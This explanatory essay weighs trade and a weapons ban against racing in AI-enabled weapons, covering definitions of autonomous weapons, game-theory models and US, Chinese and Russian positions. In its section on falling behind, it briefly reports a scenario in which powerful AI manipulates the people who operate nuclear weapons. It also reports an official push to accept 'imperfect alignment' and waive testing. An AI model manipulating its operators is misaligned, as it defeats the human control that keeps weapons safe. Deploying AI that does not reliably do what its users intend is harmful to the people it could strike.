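# An arms race in AI-enabled weapons: trade and a ban against the logic of racing

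## What an arms race in AI-enabled weapons would be

In an arms race in AI-enabled weapons, rival states quickly acquire more of these weapons or improve them in response to each other. An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which machine learning does part of the sensing, choosing or steering. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. The debate is mostly about the United States, China and Russia.

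Companies in these countries also compete to sell better AI to businesses and the public. This commercial competition is not an arms race, and it affects weapons only when its products are used in them. That can happen because much of AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts. But a lead in commercial AI does not automatically produce a lead in weapons. Military software needs data specific to its task. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, notes that it must also withstand interference far better than most civilian designs do.

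### Remote-controlled, AI-assisted and autonomous weapons

What separates these weapons is who picks the target, and when.

A person steers a remote-controlled weapon and decides what it hits. The American Switchblade 600 comes close to this. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target, destroying itself. Earlier versions could chase a chosen target on their own if the data link failed, according to Just Security, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

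In an AI-assisted weapon, software does part of the work while a person still chooses the target. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens. Software on each drone could correct the flight path after the radio signal dropped, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The software can also be separate from the weapon. Israel has reportedly used AI decision-support systems in Gaza. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes these systems as tools that inform targeting decisions.

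An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence classed it as autonomous. Its sensors and software reportedly let it find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where radio control is impossible.

Autonomous weapons predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks air-defence radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, explains how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, scans for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile systems, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. None of this needs machine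 learning. A newer Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, has a mode in which it learns before the strike what types of target look like, then matches those patterns against the view from its camera. Roughly speaking, AI adds this ability to recognise targets by sight. A weapon needs it to find a parked rocket launcher, which, unlike a working radar, gives off no signal that software can look up in a list.

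### Why states disagree on the definition

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which sorts weapons by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three classes. An autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. With the human "on the loop", the weapon does the same, but an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, with the human "in the loop", engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

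Many real weapons could fit more than one of these classes. The American company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with the operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The hardware is the same either way, so a definition based on what a weapon can do would cover the Altius, while one based on how an army uses it would not. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone raised the same problem in Libya. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its possible use against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this.

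Governments have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they discuss these weapons in Geneva. On 4 September 2026 an expert group there adopted a text, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) presented as agreement among all 128 parties to the treaty on the basic elements of a definition. The text covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal result and without intervention by a human operator. The test is capability, and according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair put on record that neither the purpose for which a system was designed nor its primary function matters. The group had considered and rejected proposals to include such criteria.

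Sari doubts that this settles much. Under earlier drafts, components had to be "functionally integrated", so a part counted only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that, read literally, this wording might make a single sensor in a large network part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. The change matters for the AI-assisted systems because SIPRI had read an earlier draft as excluding decision-support software altogether.

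Delegations also fought over the word "identify", which disappeared from the chair's draft in May 2025 and returned that December. The word matters because if a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies *and* selects *and* engages targets without a human, a state could keep a token human step in one of the three and declare the weapon outside the definition. Sari would drop the word for a different reason, which is that people and machines share the work of identifying targets in every such weapon. Even with the Harpy, humans decided beforehand that hostile radars were fair targets, compiled the library and fixed how close a match had to be, while the machine picks the particular radar.

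It is also hard to define a target "group" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to take cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one at a time, it is unclear whether a human has still selected the targets. The chair in Geneva explained that a group means a formation that the attackers themselves have determined, and that a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class remains autonomous. This helps a little, but it does not cover a formation that has broken up.

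The definition would fix what a treaty forbids, so states that intend to keep building these weapons have good reason to prefer a narrower one than states that want a ban. France has reserved the term for a fully autonomous system that can change its own rules of operation, a test that a weapon like the Harpy, with its fixed library, would not meet. Turkey accepted the September text only as a description and said that it should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties opened the way to a pact in November 2026, but they went no further.

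The American definition may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover not just the single weapon but the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

### What turns a build-up into a race

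Two states are in an arms race when each buys more weapons, or buys them sooner, because of what the other is doing. Both could buy many drones without racing each other, since they may have drawn the same lesson from the war in Ukraine, or one may be arming against a third country. The term does not imply that racing is foolish. A state may have sound reasons to race, for instance when a new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which it held a lead.

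Rivals can race to build more weapons or better ones. Britain and Germany did both before 1914. Each counted the other's battleships and tried to keep pace, and HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, outclassed every battleship then afloat and forced both navies to start building afresh. Much of the quality of AI-enabled weapons lies in software, which an army can improve without building new drones and which foreign observers cannot count by satellite.

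The third way to race is to get new capabilities from the laboratory to the troops faster. This puts pressure on testing. Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon be tested and evaluated again when its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. It also requires senior officials to approve many such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in case of "urgent military need". A government that believes it is behind will see such needs more often. A race in speed could therefore put less reliable weapons into service even if neither side ended up with more of them.

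### The security dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Writers on arms races lean on a few simple models of why states arm when they might prefer not to.

In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. A drone fleet meant to guard a coast can also attack a neighbour's, so the neighbour has to plan for that. Autonomy probably makes the dilemma worse. Whether a drone like the Altius waits for a human's permission to attack depends on its settings and on military orders. A rival can't observe either from the outside, so a cautious one will assume the drone won't wait.

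In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are questioned separately and who each gain by informing on the other. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain a great deal by arming, as it would be the only one with the weapons. The two sides can escape the dilemma only by changing what they gain from arming, for example by penalizing it or by making sure that cheating is detected in time for the other side to respond.

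A stag hunt is a game in which restraint is each side's best choice if and only if it trusts the other to show restraint. In Rousseau's example, hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare and be sure of a small meal. A hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave, but one who doubts them may go after the hare. Good evidence of a rival's intentions can therefore be enough to keep both sides from arming, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing.

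The two games can look identical from the outside, because frightened states end up armed in both. Much of the disagreement over AI-enabled weapons is about which game the great powers are playing.

### How the idea entered public debate

Talk of a robotic arms race took hold between about 2012 and 2018. The Pentagon issued its directive in 2012, and activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The CCW's members agreed that year to take up the subject and first met on it in 2014. That year the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that a race in autonomous weapons had already begun, and Chuck Hagel, then US defense secretary, put AI and robotics near the centre of a plan to keep America's military lead. In July 2015 an open letter whose signers included more than a thousand AI experts warned of an arms race and called for a ban. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary,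 said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill but might have to reconsider if authoritarian states did so. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the expert group in Geneva began its formal work. In 2018 an executive of the Chinese arms maker Norinco called autonomous weapons inevitable.

### Trade and a ban, building, or less fear

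One answer to this prospect is the trade-and-ban argument that states should avoid a robotic weapons race by trading with their rivals and jointly banning the weapons. Trade would create interdependence, meaning that breaking it off would be costly to both economies. Governments would then have a reason not to fight and to keep any treaty they had signed. The argument works only if trade restrains governments that distrust each other and each party can check that the others are keeping the ban.

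People who favor building the weapons argue that China and Russia will develop them whatever Washington does, so the United States would gain nothing by restraint and might lose a war. US defense officials have said much the same in public, that competitors may compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons by choosing to develop them. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. Some add that a rival may want the weapons in order to take something by force, in which case only an equal or better arsenal will deter it.

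The last answer starts from the security dilemma. If each state arms mainly because it fears the others, governments should work to reduce that fear, and they can begin before they agree to a ban and even while they trade very little. They might tell each other more about what their weapons do, or give up the uses that alarm a rival most. Many supporters of trade and a ban accept nearly all of this. Supporters of building object that this answer mistakes the rival's motive, and that a state arming out of ambition will accept the reassurance and keep arming.

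## The case for trading with rivals and banning the weapons

The trade-and-ban argument has no standard statement, and anyone who wants it whole has to assemble it from parts. Some parts come from older writers on commerce and peace. Others come from AI researchers who want a ban, and from recent critics of the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. Few of these people hold all of it. Put together, the argument has four premises:

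1. Trade makes war between rivals costly and conquest pointless.
2. States with less to fight over need fewer weapons.
3. A joint ban on robotic weapons removes each side's fear that the other is building them in secret.
4. A state that broke the ban would risk losing its trade, so each side has a reason to keep it.

Only the fourth premise connects the trade to the ban.

### Montesquieu, Cobden and Angell

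The first premise dates back at least to 1748, when the French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*, Book 20 of *The Spirit of the Laws*, that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace. Two nations that trade become "reciprocally dependent" because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Montesquieu also thought that commerce softened morals by spreading knowledge of how other nations live, but the modern argument rests on mutual dependence.

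The second premise appears in a speech that Richard Cobden, the British campaigner for free trade, gave in Manchester on 15 January 1846. In the text published by Liberty Fund, Cobden compared free trade to gravity, drawing people together across race, creed and language. He expected it to end the motive for great empires and for "gigantic armies and great navies". On this view, armies would shrink without a treaty because countries would no longer have a reason to keep them. Cobden thought this change was perhaps a thousand years away and admitted that he had "probably dreamt" it.

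The journalist Norman Angell made the fullest version of this argument in *The Great Illusion* (1909), during the naval race between Britain and Germany. Angell argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts, which tie the big economies together. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys the credit that gave it value, which also harms the conqueror's own banks and businesses. If the conqueror leaves property alone, he gains nothing, because its owners keep the wealth. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property.

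He also pointed to bond prices. Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82, while Norwegian three and a half per cents stood at 102 and Russian ones at 81. Investors evidently did not think a large army made a borrower safer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the great powers' guarantee of Belgium's neutrality may have helped its credit.

Angell's stated thesis was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though people often remember him as having said, a few years before the First World War, that war had become impossible. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, mocked people who claimed that the danger of war was an illusion. Angell (1912), in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, replied that the benefits of war were the illusion, not its likelihood.

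When *The Spectator* accused Angell of treating self-defence as irrational, he answered that Britain must arm as long as there was a danger of German aggression, which he thought there was. He aimed to remove the motive for attack, since nobody would need to defend against conquest if nobody believed it was profitable.

Angell thought the economic ties already existed and governments had failed to see what followed from them, so his remedy was to change public opinion. On his account, trade restrains a government only if it knows it would lose by fighting and cares about the loss. His economic argument also has little force against a government that wants territory for reasons other than wealth, and China's claim to Taiwan rests largely on such reasons. Angell knew that people fight for ideals as well as money. He devoted the second part of his book to the subject, arguing that the moral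 quarrels of modern life run through every nation rather than between nations, so war cannot settle them. This is harder to accept when the quarrel is about which nation a territory belongs to.

### Trade and arms control on one list

Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), comes closest to combining the arguments for trade and a ban. Tomasik worried mainly about governments racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. But he thought military robotics was one of the most likely ways for a robot arms race to start, and that a race in drones and autonomous weapons had to some degree begun.

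His remedies include trade, stronger arms control, better verification, stronger international institutions and less nationalism. He grouped trade with democracy among the forces that have historically made war less likely. He did not explain how trade would help a treaty hold, so the fourth premise is missing.

Tomasik acknowledged that verification had been a weak point of nuclear arms control, and that states could build robotic weapons more secretly than nuclear ones. This is a problem for the third premise as stated, because a ban alone does not remove the fear of secret building. It may add to that fear, since a state that keeps the ban would lack these weapons if its rival cheated.

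Tomasik also quoted Ted Greenwood, a writer on arms control, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a military technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop at the time. But Tomasik cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes that negotiators could build on.

The essay includes one argument against its own premise about trade. Mike Treder, a writer on nanotechnology, had suggested that countries able to make their own goods and energy with advanced nanotechnology would trade less, and so would have less reason to refrain from striking first. Tomasik was not convinced, since countries would still be desperate to trade knowledge of the technology. But the worry could apply to robots too, because a country whose automated factories made most of what it now imports would lose less by going to war.

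### The 2015 open letter

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), does not discuss trade. AI researchers presented the letter at a conference on 28 July 2015, and the institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, hosts it. An early count listed 20,171 signers, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015), and the total has since passed 34,000.

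The signers argued that if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" and the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

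This reason for a ban differs from the one in the third premise, where each great power fears the other. Here, they all have cause to fear what happens when the weapons spread to everyone else. That might be enough to bring them to an agreement even if they traded nothing and trusted each other very little. But cheap weapons made from common parts are also easy to build in breach of a ban. The signers put some hope in scientists, writing that most chemists and biologists have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons and that their professions have broadly supported the treaties against them.

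The proposed ban was also fairly narrow. It covered "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and the signers explicitly excluded cruise missiles and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. States could have kept defensive systems and most AI-assisted weapons, and continued racing to develop them.

Critics soon replied that rivals would build the weapons whatever the signers wanted. One of the letter's drafters defended the letter the following month in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*. The drafter worried less about the crude armed quadcopter a hobbyist could already build than about what states would do once they feared falling behind. The Pentagon was then trying to preserve its technological edge, and Robert Work had said that losing too much of it would undermine deterrence. The drafter expected that if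 the United States began to fight with swarms of cheap unmanned systems, its competitors would want them too. Low costs would speed the spread, since a computer the size of a credit card sold for $30.

The drafter called this motive the fear of relative gains, meaning that a state worries less about how well it is doing than about whether a rival is doing better. This fear is a good reason for a ban, which would hold both sides back equally, but it complicates the case for trade. A government may refuse a deal that makes both countries richer if it makes the rival richer faster.

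A promise not to race would probably achieve little. One of the AI principles drawn up at Asilomar, California, in 2017 was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) collected researchers' reactions. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, liked the aim but could not see what force the principle had, because each country could deny that it was racing, say that it was only making its weapons more accurate, and tell the other to relax. A ban at least answers this objection, because it sets a rule that a state either keeps or breaks.

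### Whether China is aggressive or only autocratic

Trading with China and banning AI-enabled weapons would not appeal to Washington if China were bent on attacking the United States. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 essay in Current Affairs, argues that American technologists have given no good reason to think China is. The essay replies to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, including its military uses.

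The *Current Affairs* author objects that autocracy concerns how a state treats its own people, while what matters to other countries is whether it is aggressive. By that standard, the author considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after 9/11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president, and finds nothing comparable in China's record. The author says Amodei's proposed "entente" of democracies recalls the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War, and accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma.

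The distinction is good, and people who argue for racing often blur it, but it does not settle the matter. A state's past restraint may reflect what it could do rather than what it wanted, and China's military is much stronger than it was 20 years ago. The essay does not mention that China has never renounced the use of force against Taiwan, and it does not discuss Russia, which plainly fails the test after invading Ukraine. Autocracy may also matter to a ban even if it is weak evidence of aggression, since a government that controls the press and the courts can probably hide a forbidden programme more easily.

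The essay supports only part of the trade-and-ban argument. It calls for working with China and for stronger regulation of AI through the United Nations, but it names free-market capitalism, alongside nationalism, as one of two "incredibly dangerous ideologies" behind the race. Cobden would have agreed about restraint but rejected the claim that free-market capitalism drives the race.

### Whether AI is a race at all

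In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong start from trade instead. They were writing a few weeks after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, a decision critics called a sale of national security.

Babic and Wong argue that a race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy and that neither side can easily keep from the other. AI models have neither feature. A company can shut users out, as OpenAI did with users in China. And one person's use of a model does not stop another's, as the Chinese company DeepSeek shows by releasing models that anyone can run. Babic and Wong conclude that AI is more like a stag hunt, a game in which restraint is worthwhile if each side trusts the other. Trade in chips, they say, brings American households cheaper electronics and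 gives Washington leverage, because the world comes to depend on American technology. The "stag" that the two powers could catch together is partly these commercial gains and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat and escalating, or deploying AI recklessly in a conflict.

Wong has added that the two countries may not even have the same goal. According to HDFF's *Book Talk by Dr. Brian Wong, Faculty of Political Science, Chulalongkorn University*, he argued that some countries want AI mainly to upgrade their industry, while others want it to automate office work. A Cambridge anthology, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), also challenges the idea of a two-power contest.

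This argument works better for commercial AI than for weapons. Two countries can both use a good language model, but they cannot both have the stronger army, so a lead in autonomous weapons is much more like the prize in a race than a chatbot is. Still, the type of good does not determine which game the countries are playing. A government that hoped to win a war with its drones would rather be the only one armed, and then it would not be in a stag hunt. Babic and Wong call for institutions to settle disputes but do not propose banning any weapon.

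### What trade is supposed to do

Trade could restrain a rival by weakening its motive to fight, by rewarding it for restraint, or by giving others benefits they can withdraw if it cheats. Writers on the subject tend to treat these as one mechanism, although each depends on different conditions.

Trade weakens the motive to fight even without an agreement between governments, because a break in trade would hurt both economies. Montesquieu and Angell had this effect in mind. The effect depends on both sides expecting the trade to last. Trade also discourages using weapons more directly than owning them, since a government that thinks war unlikely may still want an arsenal in case it is wrong.

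A country could offer a rival trade that it now withholds in exchange for a promise not to build the weapons. Greenwood's finding suggests why this might be necessary. If states give up only the weapons they do not much want, a state that does want them will need something in return. Washington's obvious offer to Beijing is advanced chips, whose sale it has restricted. But chips have both civilian and military uses, so they could help China build the weapons it had agreed not to build, and Washington could not take them back.

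A penalty works the other way round, through trade that is already flowing. Suppose that cheating on the ban is worth *G* to a state, that losing the trade would cost it *L*, and that *p* is the chance that its partners catch it and really do cut off trade. The threat deters cheating only if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If losing the trade would hurt four times as much as cheating would help, *p* must be above one in four to deter cheating. Much depends on verification, because a state that expects its cheating to stay hidden can ignore even a very large *L*. It also depends on the partners' willingness to cut off trade, which would hurt them too. The more the two economies depend on each other, the larger the penalty, but the less a cheater may believe it will be imposed.

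These uses of trade can conflict. A country that already trades freely can threaten to stop, but it has little more trade to offer as an incentive, while holding trade back as a bargaining chip gives up some of the mutual dependence meant to discourage war. A rival that is threatened often will also look for other suppliers or learn to make the goods itself. Babic and Wong see leverage in China's use of American technology, but that leverage gives Beijing a good reason to stop using it.

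### A ban without trade, and trade without a ban

One can support a ban without supporting trade, or trade without a ban. The signers of the 2015 letter wanted a ban and did not mention trade. Their ban could rest on the shared fear that the weapons will spread, or on each side's threat to build them if the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties on nuclear weapons while trading very little. Babic and Wong want trade and common institutions without a ban, and Angell thought Britain should keep its battleships until opinion changed. A world with trade but no ban might contain many autonomous weapons and fewer reasons to use them, though it would still be exposed to accidents and misjudgements.

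Evidence against one half of the case therefore weakens the other half only partly. If trade does not restrain rivals, the first, second and fourth premises fail, and a ban would need some other support. If nobody can check a ban, the third premise fails, and so does the fourth, because a state cannot punish cheating it cannot see, but the argument that trade helps prevent war would survive.

Russia is the hardest of the three countries to fit into the combined argument. The United States has cut most of its trade with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it has little left that it could threaten to cut. It could offer to restore trade if Russia joined a ban, but that would mean lifting sanctions it imposed because of the war. A threat to cut off trade would have to come mainly from China, which now buys much of what Russia sells and would need to care enough about the ban to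 risk that trade.

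## The case for building the weapons because rivals will

Supporters of building AI-enabled weapons think it is reckless to rely on trade or a ban, because both depend on what Beijing and Moscow choose to do. They argue that the weapons give an army a real advantage and that a rival's promise not to build them is worth little. They also argue that falling behind invites coercion or attack, and that a country plainly strong enough to win will not have to fight.

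### What the weapons offer

Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, makes the military argument in the most detail. Ferguson is a technology investor and film-maker who discloses stakes in Nvidia and many AI start-ups. He starts with the limits a crew places on a weapon. A crewed aircraft has to be large, safe to operate and able to come home. Without the crew, it can be smaller, faster and cheap enough to throw away, so an army can have many more of them. Remotely controlled aircraft still needed human operators, which made large formations hard to fly, but AI is now removing the operator too.

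Speed is another reason to build AI-enabled weapons. Ferguson argues that only AI-enabled defences could stop an attack by 10,000 drones, because people can't react fast enough. Cheap chips also let each drone carry its own AI, so it depends less on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

His evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, which he says makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, and Russia loses about 35,000 soldiers a month while recruiting 29,000. Several of these figures come from Ukrainian commanders, who have reasons to overstate them, but few people now doubt that cheap drones matter a great deal.

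It is less clear that full autonomy adds to the advantage drones give an army. Most of the drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and the ban proposed in the 2015 open letter would have allowed drones whose targets a human chooses. An army could therefore keep much of this advantage under a narrow ban. Supporters of building autonomous weapons reply that humans won't keep that role. *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers*, from the US Air Force's legal branch, the JAG Corps, predicts that competitors will push commanders to let weapons make more and more decisions themselves.

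*Accelerating AI*, by the law professor John McGinnis (2010), argued that robots might also make war less destructive. Armies often kill to protect their own soldiers, so an army that risked only machines could use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons more often. Robots are also less vulnerable to gas and germs, which would make chemical and biological weapons less useful. The war in Ukraine so far suggests the opposite. According to Ferguson, fewer than a third of casualties were fatal early in the war, when artillery and bombs caused most of them, but more than half of Russian casualties are now fatal.

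McGinnis also expected the weapons to favour the United States because of its lead in technology, and he considered that good for world peace. Ferguson wants America to build them too, but he names China as the most obvious beneficiary. China dominates drone manufacturing and its AI industry is close to America's, though it has not fought a war since 1979 and has little combat data for training military AI.

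### Why a rival's promise may be worth little

McGinnis argued that if the United States alone gave up AI-enabled weapons, hostile states would have more reason to build them. He expected a global agreement to face "the same insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament, because the weapons bring power and prestige, and because no international body could verify that states had given them up. He thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because people can do AI research in a garage, while building a bomb takes large facilities.

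McGinnis also doubted that scientists would refuse to take part, as the signers of the 2015 letter later hoped they would. The computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested an oath for AI researchers. McGinnis predicted that many would refuse it because they did not share Joy's fears, that governments would not let their scientists honour it, and that industry would pay them well to ignore it.

The point about garages is weaker for weapons than for research. A garage can produce an algorithm or a few armed drones, but not an arsenal of a million drones. McGinnis's other examples of failure were Iran and North Korea, and the great powers might be able to accept a ban that such states ignored, provided the great powers themselves complied with it.

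History provides better evidence for building the weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then broke it on a huge scale, according to Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?* (2019). The treaty had no inspections. The United States complained for years that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and then withdrew. In 2019, China backed a ban only on using autonomous weapons, which left it free to develop and produce them. A state could build a full arsenal while complying with such a ban, then break it on the first day of a war.

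Distrust of China extends to trade. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, accuses China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop its partners from enforcing them. If so, China might also expect to escape punishment for breaking an arms treaty, and the threat to cut off trade would deter it much less. But a government that bends the rules on market access may still keep an arms treaty that makes it safer.

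Washington's promises are not much more reliable. Ferguson, who thinks a treaty on AI weapons is hopeless, also criticises the first Trump administration for abandoning the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Chinese officials can cite that case just as Americans can cite the Soviet one. This mutual distrust makes a ban less likely, but it is no reason to think China is the only obstacle.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban, used the threat from rivals to argue for a treaty. In 2019 the United States opposed talks on a treaty while officially denying that it was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Russell called this combination "military suicide", because a country that won't build a weapon has a strong reason to stop its adversaries from building it. The obvious objection is that a treaty wouldn't stop adversaries who ignored it.

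### What could happen to the side that falls behind

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei describes what losing the race could mean. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one. He writes that if one country's military had AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and others did not, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice.

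Amodei is unsure whether nuclear weapons would protect a country that lagged this far behind. Powerful AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. Even if the missiles still worked, an attacker might bet that no government would start a nuclear war over a drone invasion. Other defences would need AI about as good as the attacker's. And since each generation of AI can help build the next, the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Amodei concludes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily.

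This argument depends heavily on the idea that a lead can grow until rivals cannot catch up. Leads in the drones now used in Ukraine seem to be short. Ferguson says that product cycles there last weeks, and Russia now mass-produces drones too. A country that falls behind in such weapons can copy them and catch up, unless its rival attacks first. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a country a few months behind could stay behind permanently. But then the contest that matters is over AI in general, and a ban on robotic weapons would not settle it.

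Amodei would also refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. Babic and Wong expect chip sales to give Washington leverage, but Amodei thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry regardless, so sales would only help it through the years when it is behind.

Amodei doesn't want an unlimited build-up, however. He fears that a few people could command a drone army without needing anyone else to obey, and that a democratic government might turn one on its own citizens. He therefore urges great caution with fully autonomous weapons. Business Today (2026) reported in March that Anthropic has said it will not allow its technology to be used in them. Amodei would also treat some offensive uses as crimes against humanity. That would require rivals to respect a common rule, so he evidently thinks some such rules are worthwhile.

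### Whether strength deters

The last claim is that military strength prevents war. Robert J. Marks, who wrote *The Case for Killer Robots*, made it in an op-ed quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks* (2020), which appeared on the site of the institute he directed. Marks argued that technical superiority shortens wars and also prevents them, because "No one wants to get into a fight they know they will lose." He added that campaigns for a ban restrain only countries that allow such campaigns, and so leave China and Iran free to build the weapons.

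But superiority deters a rival only if the rival knows it would lose. When so much depends on hidden software, two governments may both believe they are ahead. Superiority can also tempt the stronger side to attack. Marks was writing about Iran, which the United States attacked six years later. Ferguson thinks America lost a war it should have won, because it had expensive crewed weapons and too few drones. America's existing superiority had neither kept the peace nor brought a quick victory, though Ferguson may be right to conclude that it should have built better weapons.

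A country can also deter a rival without outclassing it, as long as it has enough weapons to make an attack fail. That justifies matching what a rival builds, and it is a strong argument against disarming alone. It doesn't show that a race will end in anyone's favour. Two rivals can't both be ahead, so if each keeps building to get there, both may spend a great deal and end up roughly where they began. They may also be less safe, since races encourage governments to skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on arms races. If Ferguson is right about who benefits most, the United States could even lose the race.

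Supporters of building the weapons can fairly answer that a government needs some margin, because it would be foolish to aim for exact equality when it can't see what its rival has. But the rival can't see that margin clearly either, and will probably take it for an attempt at superiority.

A country can match a rival without copying its weapons. Robert Work argued in 2015 that if Russia or China took people out of the loop, the United States could beat them by having humans and machines work together. Defences against swarms may well need AI, but the 2015 letter proposed banning only offensive weapons.

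### How the three governments explain themselves

American officials have adopted most of this reasoning. In *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that adversaries together made millions of cheap drones a year while American units lacked the small lethal drones they needed. He blamed red tape and concluded that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

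Hegseth's AI strategy for the renamed Department of War (2026) followed in January. He called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which presumably means AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board to waive requirements not set by law, and listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed. In June he put most drone and autonomy programmes under one manager. His order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), called fielding these systems at scale essential to "decisive military advantage".

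Hegseth wants the United States to hurry both in drones, where he says it is behind and must catch up, and in military AI, where he says it is ahead and must build on its lead. By this reasoning, it is hard to see what position in the race would justify slowing down.

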